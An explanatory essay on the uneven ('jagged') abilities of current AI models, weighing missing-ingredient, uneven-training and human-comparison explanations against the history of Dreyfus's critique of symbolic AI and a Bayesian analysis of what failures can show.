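# Does the uneven ability of AI models show that something is missing?

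## What an uneven profile is, and three explanations of it

Current AI systems have an uneven profile of ability, which researchers also call jagged. They are strong on some tasks and weak on others that a person would find equally easy or easier. In July 2025, systems from Google DeepMind and OpenAI each solved five of the six problems at the International Mathematical Olympiad, the annual contest for the world's best pre-university mathematicians. *How 'jagged intelligence' can reframe the AI debate* (Metz, 2026) reports that a few months later, Anuradha Weeraman, a software engineer in Sri Lanka, asked leading chatbots whether he should walk or drive to take his car to a repair shop 50 metres away. They advised him to walk, which would have left the car at home.

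The olympiad is a high point, a task on which a system does far better than expected from its other results. The car question is a low point, where a system does far worse. Some researchers take low points as a sign that current AI lacks a general faculty that people have. Others attribute them to what developers train the systems on, or to the habit of judging machines by what people find hard.

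### The high points in mathematics

The mathematical results have improved quickly. In 2024 Google DeepMind's systems solved four of the six olympiad problems, but human experts first had to translate the problems into a formal language, and the computation took two to three days. A year later its Gemini model worked in ordinary language within the contest's time limit and earned 35 of 42 points (Luong and Lockhart, *Advanced version of Gemini with Deep Think officially achieves gold-medal standard*, 2025). Olympiad coordinators graded the answers by the criteria they use for students and certified them, but did not examine the model or how the company ran it. OpenAI tested its model on the same problems without entering the competition (Axios, *Google and OpenAI are vying for top AI mathlete*, 2025).

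The first claims of full marks for AI systems came at the 2026 olympiad in Shanghai. Huawei announced 42 points for its system Celia, and Xiaohongshu (RedNote) announced the same score for its model dots-note-3.0. Only seven of the 666 human contestants scored 42, according to The Straits Times' *AI catches up with humans to score 100% at top maths contest* (2026). The companies received the problems after the students had sat the exam. Deedy Das, an investor, then said that he had run four more systems on the problems, from OpenAI, Anthropic, Axiom Math and Moonshot AI, and that all four had scored 42. His result deserves less weight. According to Jurnalul's *Premieră mondială* (2026), the olympiad's organisers graded only the two Chinese entries, while AI agents built on Anthropic's model Claude graded the other four, including Anthropic's own.

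### How developers train and test these systems

Most of the systems in this debate are language models. A language model is a neural network, a program made of many simple connected units, that developers train first to predict text and then to answer questions and carry out tasks. In the first stage, the network receives a passage with the last word missing and assigns a probability to every word in its vocabulary. A separate program then adjusts the strengths of the network's connections to make the real word more probable. *Jagged Intelligence*, a Yale Review essay on the limits of such models, describes this step and the one that often follows, in which human workers choose the better of several answers and developers train the model on their choices.

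Reinforcement learning, or training by reward, is now another major stage of model development. It works best where software can check success, such as whether the answer to a proof-style puzzle is right or a computer program passes its tests. A model that practises on thousands of such problems learns to break them into intermediate steps, which looks like reasoning, as the AI researcher Andrej Karpathy wrote in a passage quoted by Willison (2025). Google DeepMind gave its 2025 olympiad model extra reinforcement learning on theorem-proving and problem-solving data, a collection of good solutions to consult, and some hints on how to approach olympiad problems. The model's strength in mathematics therefore came at least partly from deliberate effort in that subject.

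Developers compare models on benchmarks, which are fixed sets of test problems. FrontierMath, for example, consists of hundreds of mathematical problems that run from undergraduate to research level. Benchmark scores can mislead if the test problems, or close copies of them, were in a model's training data, which is called contamination. The Yale Review reports that OpenAI's GPT-4 did very well on programming problems published before its training data ended in 2021 and much worse on later ones, which suggests that the earlier problems were in its training data. Contamination is less likely with the olympiad because its problems are new each year.

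### Where the word came from, and two kinds of unevenness

The image of a jagged edge comes from a 2023 paper by Fabrizio Dell'Acqua, Ethan Mollick and seven co-authors about management consultants who used AI in their work. They described a "jagged technological frontier". Tasks inside it are easy for AI, while others that seem about as difficult lie outside. On 25 July 2024 Karpathy, a founding researcher at OpenAI, posted "jagged intelligence" as his own coinage. Mollick replied three minutes later with a link to the 2023 paper, and Karpathy conceded that he might have come across it (O'Toole 2026, *Phrase*, in a note to the American Dialect Society's mailing list).

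In *Jagged Intelligence*, Karpathy noted that leading models of the time could solve complex mathematical problems but claimed that 9.11 is bigger than 9.9 and miscounted the letter r in "barrier". They could name thousands of dog breeds and flowers but could not tell whether two circles overlap. He contrasted this with people, whose abilities are "all highly correlated" and improve together from birth to adulthood. The models' failures are surprising because a person who can prove a hard theorem can nearly always compare two decimals, so people expect a model that can do the first to do the second. Researchers can find out by measurement whether models' abilities are also correlated and share what psychologists call a general factor (a single statistical dimension that accounts for much of the correlation between scores on different tests).

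Unevenness can mean two things. One is a gap between fields. Toner, a policy researcher at Georgetown University, recalled in the talk *Taking Jaggedness Seriously* that the best models of a year earlier answered about half of a set of PhD-level questions but struggled to say whether two lines in a picture crossed once or twice. The gap between tasks on a screen and tasks in the physical world is wider still. Robots succeed at 12% of real household tasks, according to Stanford's 2026 AI Index, cited in *Faster AI, Uneven Frontier* (2026).

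The other is a gap between problems that look almost the same. Gans (2026), in *A Model of Artificial Jagged Intelligence*, described users who get a correct answer to one question and a confident, wrong answer to a similar one, because a small change in phrasing, length or formatting can change the result. Users can learn to plan around a weakness in a whole field, but they get no warning of an isolated failure in a field where the model is strong, and its average score there can look good despite the failure. A shortage of training data easily explains the first kind of gap, such as robots lagging behind chatbots, but it less easily explains why a model solves one arithmetic problem and fails a reworded copy.

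Morris, Altman and colleagues (2026), in *Characterizing Model Jaggedness Supports Safety and Usability*, proposed a way to put a number on gaps between fields. For each task they take the model's score x, subtract the human average μ and divide by the human standard deviation σ, the usual measure of how widely people's scores spread:

z = (x − μ) / σ

Each task's z value is capped at a limit such as 3 in either direction, so that one extreme result cannot dominate. The jaggedness index J is the standard deviation of these values across tasks. A model that is equally far above people on every task, or equally far below them on every task, has an index of 0.

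Morris and colleagues give a worked example with two tasks. On AIME 2025, an American school mathematics competition, Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro scored 13.20 against a human average of 6.24 and a standard deviation of 3.5, so z is 1.99. On ARC-AGI-1, a set of visual puzzles, it scored 41% against a human average of 64.2%, so z is −1.02. That gives J = 1.50. For the later Gemini 3 Pro, the z values are 2.29 and 0.47, and J falls to 0.91. Two tasks are far too few to show that models are becoming more even, and Morris and colleagues offer the figures only as an illustration. Because of the cap, once a model is more than three standard deviations above people in mathematics, further progress there no longer raises the index, while progress on weak tasks still lowers it.

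### Three explanations

The missing-ingredient explanation is that the low points all occur because current systems lack one general faculty. Ilya Sutskever, a co-founder of OpenAI, summarized this view in a remark quoted in The Yale Review: "These models somehow just generalize dramatically worse than people." Generalization means doing well on problems that differ from those in the training data. François Chollet, who designs puzzle benchmarks on which ordinary people do well, told Metz that AI has "a lot of different skills" but no general intelligence. The Yale Review's essay suggests that models lack a body and motivation, since people seek out information, act on the world and care about the consequences, while a text predictor does none of this. Another candidate is continual learning, which means gaining lasting new skills after deployment without losing old ones.

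These candidates would produce different low points. A system without a body should fail at physical tasks, and perhaps at questions about them, such as the one about the car. A system that cannot keep learning should fail at jobs that last for weeks. A system that generalizes poorly should fail wherever a problem is new. So anyone who says that "something is missing" needs to say what it is. The more candidates the view allows, the less any single failure supports it.

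On the uneven-training explanation, models are strong where training data and checkable rewards are plentiful and weak where they are thin. In *2025 LLM Year in Review*, published in December 2025, Karpathy wrote that models "spike" near domains where automatic checking is possible, because developers have optimised them to imitate text, collect rewards in mathematical puzzles and win users' votes. Toner argued that models improve faster at mathematics and code than at business strategy and event planning because a reward signal is much easier to set up for the first two. She added causes that have little to do with difficulty, such as whether the relevant context exists as text. Managing a university's finances, for example, may depend on outdated guidance and on knowing whom to phone.

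*Artificial Jagged Intelligence as Uneven Optimization Energy Allocation* (2026) formalizes this explanation by modeling training as a fixed total of updates to the network, divided among abilities. If the updates keep going to a few abilities, the gains must differ by at least an amount that the paper derives. Training one ability slows progress on the others, unless they share enough structure for progress to carry over. So if proofs and everyday planning have much in common inside the network, training on proofs should also improve planning, and a model that excels at one and fails at the other needs some further explanation.

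The human-comparison explanation is that any non-human system will look uneven when people define difficulty by what they find hard. Morris and colleagues call jaggedness "an inherently anthropocentric concept", and on their index a model with the same strengths and weaknesses as the human population would count as smooth. *AI Must Embrace Specialization via Superhuman Adaptable Intelligence* (2026) argues that people are specialists too, adapted to the tasks that mattered in evolution and poor at others, such as chess.

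Chilson and Schwitzgebel (2026), in *Artificial Intelligence as Strange Intelligence*, make the fullest case that AI looks uneven because we measure it against human abilities. They define intelligence as the capacity to use information to achieve goals in environments. They argue that a single scale can't mean much, because there are too many kinds of goal and environment and no neutral way to weight them. We should expect a system built unlike a brain to fail in ways unfamiliar to us. Optical illusions fool people in ways that would look absurd to a creature immune to them, and nobody concludes that people lack general intelligence. The argument shows that one odd failure is weak evidence that a system lacks it. It explains less about why a particular failure occurs, and someone who needs a car repaired will care more about whether the system gets it right than about whose standard is used.

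The explanations can overlap. *Cognitive Dark Matter* (2026) attributes models' low points to human brain functions that shape behaviour but leave little trace in it, so ordinary training data does not capture them. On this account, something is missing, and the remedy is better data, such as recordings of eye movements, people thinking aloud as they work, and brain activity. Karpathy similarly singled out a lack of "cognitive self-knowledge" in a 2024 post, but thought the failures were not fundamental. Taken separately, though, the three explanations have different implications.

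| Question | Missing ingredient | Uneven training | Human comparison |
|---|---|---|---|
| Do low points share a cause? | Yes, one absent faculty | No, many separate gaps in data and rewards | Only the human yardstick |
| Do they recur in every laboratory's models? | Yes, while all use the same basic method | Yes where data and rewards are alike, otherwise no | Some low points everywhere, not always the same ones |
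| Do they survive scale and targeted training? | Yes; a fix for one leaves its relatives | Scale alone may leave them; targeted training removes them | Any one may go, but some will remain |
| Do they close together or one by one? | Together, once someone supplies the ingredient | One by one, the easily checked first | In no set order, and never completely |

The question about laboratories does the least to distinguish the explanations. Large developers train their models on much of the same public text and reward them for many of the same checkable tasks, so a failure common to all their models is consistent with every explanation. Scale alone doesn't settle much either. *LLM Jaggedness Unlocks Scientific Creativity* (2026) lists earlier findings that larger models can do worse on certain benchmarks and that more computation per answer can lower accuracy. Both the missing-ingredient and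 the uneven-training explanations can account for these findings.

Targeted training is more informative, provided that testers look beyond the repaired task. Once a newspaper prints the car question and its answer, developers may train the next model on that text, so a correct answer from that model is weak evidence of anything. A more useful test is a set of new questions that depend on the same kind of everyday fact. Metz reported that many of the failures noted in 2024 and early 2025 had already disappeared, and Alex Imas, an economist at the University of Chicago, told him that "the valleys in the technology are closing." If uneven training is the explanation, we would expect failures to be repaired one by one like this. Someone who thinks an ingredient is missing can reply that new weaknesses keep appearing beside the old ones, but this reply is persuasive only if they appear about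 as fast as developers fix them.

Whether a model's low points share a cause is the hardest of the four questions to answer from its behavior alone, because similar failures can have different causes. *Where Does Jagged Competence Come From?* (2026) observes that in a large system, researchers rarely know which intermediate results a task requires, or whether the network computes, keeps and uses them.

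## The historical record: what critics inferred from symbolic AI's uneven results

Symbolic AI, the leading approach to artificial intelligence from the mid-1950s to the 1980s, stored facts about the world as symbols, such as words or logical formulas, and gave the computer explicit rules for combining them. People wrote the rules by hand, so a program had only the knowledge somebody had managed to spell out.

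Symbolic AI's results were uneven too. By the early 1960s, programs could prove theorems in logic, but none could reliably read a page of a printed book or translate a children's story. Critics and defenders argued over what this meant in terms similar to those people now use about language models, and their argument is useful because we know how it turned out.

The best-known critic was Hubert Dreyfus, a philosopher at MIT. His RAND Corporation paper *Alchemy and Artificial Intelligence* (1965) compared the field's progress with its leaders' forecasts. In 1957 Herbert Simon, one of the field's founders, had predicted that within ten years a computer would be world chess champion, prove an important new theorem and write music that critics valued, and that most theories in psychology would take the form of computer programs. In 1965, two years before the deadline, none of this looked close.

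### Early success and sudden difficulty in four fields

Games gave the field its best early results. Arthur Samuel's checkers program played a fairly interesting game by 1955 and later beat a former champion of Connecticut. A group at Los Alamos wrote a chess program that played legal moves on a six-by-six board and beat a weak player. Programs for the full board followed, including one by Allen Newell, J. C. Shaw and Simon, who reported in 1958 that it was good in the opening. In October 1960 a ten-year-old novice beat it in 35 moves. Dreyfus concluded that the only improvement in nine years was that a machine now played poorly on a full board instead of a small one.

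In problem solving, the Logic Theorist, a program by the same three researchers, proved 38 of 52 theorems from *Principia Mathematica*, a treatise on the foundations of mathematics. It used heuristics, rules of thumb that narrow a search. Two years later their General Problem Solver could handle puzzles such as getting missionaries and cannibals across a river. By the end of 1962 Newell was admitting that most of the problems of organizing such programs were still partly unsolved. Herbert Gelernter, whose program proved theorems in school geometry, wrote in 1960 that hardly any expert would deny that machines would be proving interesting theorems in number theory three years later, but by 1963 none were.

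Machine translation was symbolic AI's earliest success and its clearest failure. In 1954 Anthony Oettinger produced a mechanical dictionary, which replaced words one by one with their foreign equivalents. Over the next ten years, five US government agencies spent about 16 million dollars on machine translation. Researchers learned more about how complicated grammar and meaning are, but they did not build a working translator, and Oettinger's laboratory at Harvard dropped its work on Russian.

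The last case was pattern recognition. Programs could transcribe hand-sent Morse code and learn to recognize hand-printed letters, but a programmer usually had to tell them which features to look for. In 1957 one researcher expected that within about two years a machine would be able to read a whole page at a glance. In 1963 Oettinger could foresee only machines that read very uniform material, such as ordinary typescript.

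The record fits this pattern less neatly than the list suggests. Dreyfus himself wrote that pattern recognition had no simple early successes, so early success was followed by difficulty in three of the four fields. One of the supposedly stalled fields also improved greatly when the logician Hao Wang wrote a program that proved all 52 of the *Principia* theorems in under five minutes, without heuristics. Dreyfus took this as evidence against heuristics, but it also shows that a better method could still bring large gains.

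Yehoshua Bar-Hillel, a philosopher who had worked on machine translation, had already offered an explanation of the early successes. In a passage that Dreyfus quotes, he wrote that researchers had quickly solved many translation problems and so believed that a working system was close, but that these were only the simplest problems and the few that remained were the hard ones. This explains a slowdown without assuming that any faculty is missing. People solve easy problems first, so progress will slow in any field whose problems vary in difficulty, whatever makes the remaining ones hard.

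Bar-Hillel thought they were hard because they required knowledge about the world. He imagined a story in which little John looks for his toy box and finds it, followed by the sentence "The box was in the pen." A reader knows that this pen is a playpen, because toy boxes don't fit inside writing pens. A dictionary and a grammar don't include the sizes of pens and boxes. Bar-Hillel thought it hopeless to supply a computer with all such facts, since people know far too many, and he claimed that no imaginable program could choose the right meaning of "pen."

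### From the pattern to three missing abilities

Dreyfus thought the trouble in all four fields had a single cause. To find it, he compared what programs did with what people reported when they thought aloud. He named three forms of human information processing that he believed the programs lacked.

The first, fringe consciousness, is the ability to use information without attending to it. A chess player thinking aloud began by saying he noticed that an opposing rook had no defender, and only then worked through possible moves. Newell, Shaw and Simon themselves estimated that people consider fewer than 100 positions before a move, so Dreyfus thought it unlikely that the player had found the rook by checking every piece in turn. He called noticing the rook "zeroing in" and working through the moves "counting out", and argued that programs could do only the second.

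Essence/accident discrimination is the ability to tell what matters in a problem from what doesn't. Dreyfus found evidence in the programmers' own work that their programs lacked it. To help their program plan, Newell, Shaw and Simon had sorted its twelve logical operations by hand into eight essential and four inessential ones before it ran, so people had already done the part of the job that calls for insight. When the program was compared with a student working on a logic exercise, the student went back to correct an earlier step, and Newell and Simon acknowledged that nothing in their program corresponded to this.

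The third is ambiguity tolerance. A child told "Stand near me" in a crowd should stay within reach, while a fellow scientist at Los Alamos who is told the same thing might rightly stand a mile away. Listeners make the phrase only as precise as the occasion requires. Recognizing a face or a painter's style, on his account, takes all three abilities at once.

He then argued that a computer could not do without them, because each attempt to replace them with explicit instructions runs into a problem. A program that bets on horses can use age, jockey and past results, but the horse might be allergic to goldenrod, or the jockey might have just quarrelled with the owner, and nobody can list everything that might matter. If a second program picks out what is relevant, it needs its own rules for relevance, and so on without end. And if the meaning of each word depends on the others around it, a program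 that must fix every meaning exactly has no word it can start with.

He used the three abilities to divide intelligent activity into four areas. The first is simple association, such as memorizing nonsense syllables or looking up words one by one. The second is non-formal activity, such as understanding ordinary language, guessing riddles and recognizing varied or distorted patterns. The third is simple formal activity, where the rules are exact and the calculation manageable, as in tic-tac-toe, checkers and elementary logic. The fourth is complex formal activity, where the rules are exact but there are too many possibilities to work through, as in chess and Go. Computers could handle the first and third areas, but they could handle the fourth only to a small extent and the second not at all.

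The argument has six steps:

1. In all four fields, programs dealt with simple tasks and then made little headway on harder ones.
2. On the simple tasks, a program could list the possibilities and check them by fixed rules. The harder tasks involve too many possibilities, or too many facts that might matter.
3. People manage the harder tasks without such a list, because they have fringe consciousness, tell the essential from the accidental, and tolerate ambiguity.
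4. A digital computer handles only explicit, unambiguous items in separate steps, so it cannot have these abilities.
5. A digital computer could in principle simulate the physics of a brain, but nobody knows the equations, and solving them would take far too long.
6. Therefore digital computers will fail at non-formal tasks and make only slight progress on complex formal ones.

The evidence from the four fields bears on the first three steps but gives almost no support to the fourth, which is a claim about what a computer is. Someone could accept everything Dreyfus wrote about chess players and translators and still think that another kind of program, running on the same kind of machine, would succeed. He saw that his conclusion also needed the fifth step, to rule this out.

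He wrote that "the boundary may be near" and recommended that researchers build systems in which people do the zeroing in and computers do the counting out. In his view, significant progress in the second and fourth areas would require an entirely different kind of computer.

### Papert's reply

Seymour Papert, a mathematician and one of the leaders of AI research at MIT, replied to Dreyfus in *The Artificial Intelligence of Hubert L. Dreyfus* (1968), an MIT memo marked as a draft. Much of the memo is abusive, but it contains three objections that still apply to arguments from uneven results.

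Papert's first objection was that nobody had measured the stagnation. To show that a field has stalled, one needs a measure of progress and some idea of how much progress would refute the claim, and Dreyfus had supplied neither. According to Papert, most of the programs Dreyfus discussed came from a 1963 anthology that reprinted the earliest work in the field. Someone who reads only the early papers will see early success and no later progress. Meanwhile Richard Greenblatt, also at MIT, had written a much better chess program. In 1967 Papert arranged for Dreyfus to play it, and the program won. Dreyfus protested that he had been stating a fact, not making a prediction, when he said that chess programs could not play even amateur chess.

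Papert added that progress may be hard for an outsider to see. Aviation pioneers built and flew whole aeroplanes, while later engineers specialised in metals or airflow and could not have built one alone. Critics had mocked an MIT robot that took minutes to pick up a block, but its builders had chosen a slow camera because it made the programs easier to change. They cut the time to a tenth before the critical article appeared, though Papert thought the improvement was as meaningless as the original time.

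The second objection was that Dreyfus posed his questions as yes or no. Asking whether computers can play chess excludes the answer that some of them play it to some degree. Dreyfus counted checkers as programmable and chess as mostly not, and that division depended on the yes-or-no framing. A checkers player has about 7 legal moves in a typical position and a chess player about 30. Looking six moves ahead means examining about 7⁶, or 118,000, sequences in checkers and 30⁶, or 729 million, in chess. The difference is large, but it is one of quantity, and faster machines can make it up.

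Dreyfus had written that a checkers program could explore all possibilities to a depth of as many as twenty moves. Papert calculated that even with only five legal moves per position, twenty moves give 5²⁰ sequences, about 95 trillion. At one microsecond per sequence, choosing a single move would take three years. Samuel's checkers program must therefore have ignored most possibilities, as the chess programs did, and it still played well.

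The third objection was about size. Even if the failures showed that the tasks were too much for the computers of the time, a machine with a thousand or a million times the capacity might do better. Papert complained that Dreyfus never considered this and drew conclusions about all digital computers from the small machines of the first decade. The complaint goes a little too far, because the 1965 paper grants that only experiment can show how much more newer and faster machines will be able to do. But the paper gives no figures for capacity, and it treats the recent slowdown as a sign that the limit is close.

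Papert also challenged the reasoning behind the three abilities. He argued that a bettor at the races overlooks allergies and quarrels too, so a machine that sometimes misses a decisive fact is only as fallible as a person. He also argued that the supposed circle in the meanings of words need not be vicious. In the equations x + y = 101 and x − y = 99, each unknown depends on the other, but a schoolchild can still find that x is 100 and y is 1. Above all, he asked whether a program plays bad chess "because it is a computer or because it is an ignorant computer". He thought a fair test would match machine and person for knowledge, for instance by setting a chess program against a human beginner, and that the computer would win.

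He contrasted two theories of intelligence. On the faculty theory, intelligence comes from a special property of the brain. On the epistemological theory, it comes from having a great deal of knowledge and ways of operating on it. The faculty theory is close to the missing-ingredient explanation of today's low points. The epistemological theory resembles the uneven-training explanation, since both predict weakness wherever a system's knowledge is thin. If the epistemological theory is right, small programs should fail widely, and their failures are weak evidence of how large ones would perform.

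Papert's objections show that the conclusion did not follow from the evidence, but not that it was false. He asked for measurements, then declared that progress was steady while offering hardly any of his own. In 1968, nobody could build a machine a million times larger to see what it would do. Any failure can be blamed on a machine being too small unless the person making that argument says roughly how much capacity each task should need, and Papert didn't.

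### An obstacle that neither side had listed

In 1969 John McCarthy, another founder of the field, and Patrick Hayes described what they called the frame problem. They wanted a program to reason in formal logic about the results of actions. In one of their examples, a person looks up a telephone number and then makes a call. To prove that this plan works, they had to add a statement that someone who has a telephone still has it after looking up a number, because this did not follow from their other statements. With n actions and m facts that might change, a programmer may need up to n × m statements, or 10,000 for 20 actions and 500 facts. Most of these record that an action leaves a fact unchanged.

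People do not consult such a list. Neither Simon's forecasts nor the difficulties in the 1965 paper include this problem, although the paper's worry about endless relevant facts is closely related. Logicians later found compact solutions to the narrow version. In 1991 Raymond Reiter showed that a programmer can often write one rule per fact, which names the actions that change the fact and keeps it the same otherwise. The wider problem remained of knowing what matters in a situation that nobody has described in advance.

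The previous section's question about taking a car to a repair shop depends on the same kind of fact, since a driver who walks there leaves the car at home. But the similarity doesn't prove a common cause. A language model doesn't contain a list of logical statements from which one could be missing, so its mistake must arise in another way.

A few years after Papert's denial, symbolic AI ran into more trouble of this sort, and the trouble lasted. Around 1970 Terry Winograd at MIT wrote a program that obeyed English commands about a simulated table of blocks, and researchers hoped to join such miniature worlds together until they covered the real one. Hubert Dreyfus and his brother Stuart, an engineer, looked back on this effort in the late 1980s in *Making a Mind Versus Modeling the Brain*. They judged that it had failed because each small world already relied on a background of common sense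 that nobody could write down. Winograd himself lost faith in the approach. Marvin Minsky, Papert's colleague, had expected the main problem of AI to be solved within a generation, but in 1982 he told a reporter that it was one of the hardest science had ever undertaken.

### What happened to the four fields

Each of the four fields has since moved far beyond its state in 1965, but by different routes.

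| Field | State in 1965 | Later landmarks | What closed the gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| Game playing | Chess programs lose to novices | World chess champion loses in 1997; a leading Go player loses in 2016 | Chess: more search and computing power. Go: learned networks combined with search |
| Problem solving | Simple puzzles and textbook theorems | A program settles an open question in algebra in 1996; olympiad gold-medal standard in 2025 | Search for the first, learned networks for the second; everyday problems only in part |
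| Translation | Word-by-word dictionaries | Free statistical translation online in 2006; neural translation in 2016 | Learning from translated texts, then learned networks |
| Pattern recognition | Morse code, typed and hand-printed characters | Networks read bank cheques in the 1990s; a leap in photo recognition in 2012 | Learned networks, with more data and computing power |

Chess fits Papert's account best. Programs improved gradually, from Greenblatt's, which could beat amateurs, to Deep Thought, which beat the grandmaster Bent Larsen in 1988. In 1997 IBM's Deep Blue defeated the world champion, Garry Kasparov. It examined up to 200 million positions per second on specially built chips and scored them with a formula that its designers had tuned with the help of strong players. This was counting out on an enormous scale, with little like fringe consciousness. Simon had predicted a champion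 program within ten years, but it took forty, and it used one of the methods that the 1965 paper had declared nearly exhausted.

In Go, however, a typical position has around 250 legal moves, and search alone left programs well below the best professionals. DeepMind's AlphaGo, which beat the champion Lee Sedol four games to one in 2016, used a neural network trained on millions of positions to suggest a few promising moves, and a second network to estimate who was winning. It then searched ahead from those moves. A successor, AlphaZero, beat a leading chess program in 2017 while examining roughly a thousandth as many positions per second. These systems divide the work much as Dreyfus said chess players do, between zeroing in and counting out. His description was therefore a fairly good guide to what worked, but he was wrong that a digital computer could only count out.

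In mathematics, search alone produced the first real success. In 1996 a program by William McCune proved the Robbins conjecture, an algebra problem that had been open since the 1930s. The recent olympiad results came from language models. Progress has been slower on everyday problems, which nobody has set out neatly in advance. Language models now help with many of these but still fail on some, such as the car question, so this gap has only partly closed.

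Machine translation needed a new method. An official report in 1966 found that research had produced little for the money spent, and US funding collapsed. Around 1990, IBM researchers stopped writing rules and began counting how words and phrases matched up in large collections of translated text. Google offered this kind of translation from 2006 and began replacing it with neural networks in 2016. Sentences like Bar-Hillel's remained difficult for longer. In 2012 Hector Levesque and colleagues published a set of them. In one, a trophy doesn't fit in a suitcase because "it" is too big, and the reader must work out what "it" refers to. At first, programs did little better than guessing. By 2019 a language model with extra training got about 90% right, though nobody had given it a list of object sizes.

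Pattern recognition also came only with learned networks. In 2012 Alex Krizhevsky, Ilya Sutskever and Geoffrey Hinton entered a network in a contest to name the main object in photographs, with five guesses allowed for each. It failed on 15% of the photographs, and the next best entry failed on 26%. The network had worked out for itself which features to look for, using 1.2 million labelled photographs. Dreyfus had quoted two researchers who said that working out features was the most important kind of learning and that no program of their day could do it.

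Reading print is an exception. Papert argued that the obstacle was cost, since a machine had to read a word for less than a typist charged. He wrote that by 1968 one could buy several dozen kinds of print reader.

### Why both sides can claim the outcome

Those who think Dreyfus was right can point to the change of method. In a neural network, knowledge lies in the strengths of many connections, and no one can read it off as a list of facts and rules. The 1965 paper quotes the engineer Claude Shannon, who imagined a future computer that worked with patterns and vague similarities. The attempt to put everything into explicit rules, which the paper attacked, failed at translation and vision.

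Dreyfus's opponents can point out that the networks run on digital computers of the same general kind as those of 1965, doing additions and multiplications in separate steps. The paper was wrong that significant progress would need a different sort of computer. The mistake lies mainly in the fifth step of the argument, where Dreyfus dismissed simulating a brain as impractical because he assumed it would require the brain's actual equations. Networks only loosely based on the brain, with connections adjusted by training, turned out to be enough for many of the tasks he had in mind. Frank Rosenblatt had been training a simple network of this kind, the perceptron, since the late 1950s, but his work is missing from the paper's bibliography.

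Size mattered as well, as Papert had said it might. The IBM 7094, a large 1960s computer that he mentions, did at most a few hundred thousand calculations per second. The two graphics processors that trained the photo-recognition network of 2012 did about three trillion, roughly ten million times as many. Broadly similar learning methods had been around since the 1980s but had managed little beyond recognizing handwriting and other small tasks. The method only showed its strength once the machines and the data were large enough, so it is hard to separate the method's contribution from that of the machines.

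In 1969 Papert himself made a version of the inference he had condemned a year earlier, from the limits of small, early systems to the prospects of larger ones. That year he and Minsky published *Perceptrons*, which proved that networks with a single layer of adjustable connections needed an impractically large number of parts to do certain simple things, such as tell whether the number of dots in a picture is odd or even. They also expected networks with more layers to be sterile, though they called this an intuitive judgment and said the question deserved research. According to Dreyfus and Dreyfus, the book persuaded almost everyone in AI that networks were finished, and Rosenblatt lost his funding.

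Dreyfus's short-term forecasts were good. Although he was an outsider who did not program and he contradicted most experts, he correctly predicted that Simon's deadline would pass unmet and that the field's optimism would fade. He also gave good reasons, especially about ambiguity and context, which troubled translation programs for decades. His error was to treat these difficulties as limits on what computers could ever do. Someone who says "computers can't do that" about every task will be right about each one until a computer does it, so Dreyfus deserves only modest credit for being right in 1967.

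His ranking of tasks deserves more credit, because it roughly matches the order in which machines mastered them. Simple formal tasks came first, then complex formal ones such as chess, and then non-formal ones such as translation and recognizing objects. The match isn't exact, since machines translated usefully and read cheques before they beat the best Go players. The broad pattern, that formal reasoning is easier for machines than ordinary perception, is close to what people now call Moravec's paradox.

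AI's weak areas in 1965 also give some support to each side of the present dispute. Several shared a cause, the reliance on hand-written rules, and the move to learned networks closed the gaps in vision, translation and Go within about five years of each other. This is roughly what the missing-ingredient explanation predicts. But progress in chess came from search and computing power, reading print became cheaper, and nobody had to build fringe consciousness as a separate part. Critics were right that something was missing, but they were much less successful at saying what it was or what sort of machine could have it.

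Dreyfus and Dreyfus also had doubts about learned networks, and warned that the old problem of common sense might return in another form. A network has to generalize from its examples to new cases of the same type, but the examples do not settle what counts as the same type. After 2, 4, 8, a person will probably continue with 16, because each number is double the last. Someone who continues with 14 is also following a rule, since the gaps are then 2, 4 and 6. A network's surprising answer can be described as a failure to generalize, or as the result of a different rule that it had been following unnoticed all along. Designers can prevent some surprises by limiting the rules a network can learn, but the brothers objected that the good sense would then be the designer's, fixed in advance for the situations the designer had thought of. They suspected that a network would share people's sense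 of a reasonable generalization only if it also had needs, emotions and a body like theirs.

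## Theoretical arguments about what unevenness can show

Dreyfus inferred from a pattern of successes and failures that computers lacked certain abilities. The strength of this inference depends on how likely the same pattern would be if nothing were missing. If the pattern would be nearly as likely either way, it is only weak evidence that something is missing.

### How much an uneven profile can count for

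A calculation with invented numbers gives a sense of the size of the effect. Suppose someone is undecided, and gives the missing-ingredient explanation a probability of 50% and its two rivals 50% between them. They think that an uneven profile has a 0.9 chance of appearing if an ingredient is missing, and a 0.8 chance if one of the rivals is right. Bayes' rule, the standard formula for revising a probability in the light of evidence, gives

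(0.5 × 0.9) / (0.5 × 0.9 + 0.5 × 0.8) ≈ 0.53

So the uneven profile moves them from 50% to about 53%. Now suppose they make a sharper observation, with a chance of 0.6 if an ingredient is missing and only 0.1 otherwise:

(0.5 × 0.6) / (0.5 × 0.6 + 0.5 × 0.1) ≈ 0.86

If an ingredient is missing, the sharper observation is less likely than the uneven profile (0.6 against 0.9), but it is much stronger evidence because the rival explanations make it improbable. The 0.8 probability of an uneven profile with no missing ingredient may even be too low. Training data and checkable rewards are plentiful in some fields and scarce in others, so if the uneven-training explanation is right, an even profile would be very surprising. Raising the 0.8 to 0.9 would make the uneven profile equally likely with or without a missing ingredient, so observing it would leave the probability that one is missing at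 50%.

The sharper test can also count against a missing ingredient. The likelihood that the observation fails to appear is 0.4 if an ingredient is missing and 0.9 if none is, so its absence lowers the probability of a missing ingredient to about 31%.

More examples of failure add less evidence that something is missing than they seem to. If ten failures were independent and each multiplied the odds by 0.9/0.8, together they would raise someone's probability from 50% to 76%. But they aren't independent. Once a person knows that models fail in odd places, another odd failure is roughly what every explanation would lead them to expect. People also share failures because they are absurd, so a collection of them is a poor sample of what models do.

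Three kinds of observation would come closer to the sharp case. The first is a weakness that persists where data and automatic checking are abundant. Software can generate and mark unlimited arithmetic, so if a model trained on millions of sums still failed at slightly longer ones, a shortage of data could hardly be the reason. People also make mistakes on long sums, so the model should be compared with a careful person who has pencil and paper. The second is a group of unrelated weaknesses that all disappear after a change of method, without any added data for them. The third, and most direct, would be an experiment in which adding the suspected ingredient to one of two otherwise identical systems reduced its failures across many kinds of task.

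People will disagree about whether 0.6 and 0.1 are the right figures for any of these. The calculation is still useful because to do it they have to say what they expect before they see the result.

### Moravec's paradox and its evolutionary explanation

An explanation is also easier to test if it predicts which abilities will be weak. The best-known prediction of this kind came from robotics. In his 1988 book *Mind Children*, Hans Moravec, a researcher at Carnegie Mellon University, wrote that computers could fairly easily reach adult level in intelligence tests or checkers, but that it was "difficult or impossible to give them the skills of a one-year-old" in perception and movement (quoted in *Fact checking Moravec's paradox*, 2026). People now call this Moravec's paradox and usually shorten it to say that what is hard for people is easy for machines, and the reverse.

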